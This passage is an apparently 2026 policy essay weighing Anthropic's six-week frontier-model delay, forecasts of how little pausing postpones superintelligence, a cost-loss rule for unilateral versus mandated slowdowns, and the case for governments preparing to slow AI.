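Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is probably because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work would continue during the delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough.

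The waiting period may matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is nearly as good. All these figures come from one group's model of a process that nobody has observed, so they are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

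Anthropic says the delay was for improving security, and two to three days is also a poor measure of that. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. If some of those issues could have let a thief steal a model, the delay may have been worthwhile even if it postponed nothing.

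Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. It accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not see a heavy cost, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

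In September, Fortune quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions. The cost-loss rule supports his request, because a company that slows down alone bears the full cost and prevents very little of the danger, so its r is close to zero. In the water example, a system that prevented only 3 per cent of the loss would have a threshold of 133 per cent, so no warning could justify it. A precaution that prevents so little is worthwhile only if the potential loss is enormous. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies in this position, each of which might prefer that all of them slow down but does not want to go first.

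A law that applied to every company would raise r for all of them. Amodei wants one that blocks the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and tests but doubts they would have much effect without enforcement, since a company could satisfy the law with a report that revealed little.

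### Acting early on weak evidence

Lifland and his colleagues want AI companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. They think learning how to make superintelligent AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so one country can't gain enough time by itself. If AI is already speeding up AI research, each month of waiting uses up more of the remaining lead time than the month before. Companies can end a pause at any time if it proves mistaken, but a loss of control over AI may be irreversible.

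Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. In the rule's terms, he thinks a pause by American companies alone could have a negative r, meaning it would increase the expected loss.

The evidence for an imminent danger is also weak. Much of it rests on METR's estimate, which outsiders still can't check. A government that halts a technology on such evidence may deprive people of new medicines and, if nothing happens, may find that nobody believes its next warning. The size of the possible catastrophe is not enough to justify a halt because, as in Pascal's wager, an enormous L would justify almost any precaution, including ones that conflict, such as pausing to avoid an accident and hurrying to stay ahead of China.

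In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Fist and Khan argue that slowing AI would have serious downsides, but that the government should prepare now so that it could slow AI later. They favour measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. This is like the water company paying for the design and permits before it decides on the whole system.

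On the present evidence, preparing seems the best course for most governments. They can fund security work, require companies to report more, and work out how to verify a slowdown without settling whether the risk is 1 per cent or 20 per cent. But a government can keep preparing and never decide to act. If Lifland is right about the pace of research, a government that spends 2027 preparing may have no time left to use what it has prepared. Governments should therefore write down now which findings would lead them to act, such as a second independent measurement showing that AI research has doubled in speed, and which precaution would follow from each.
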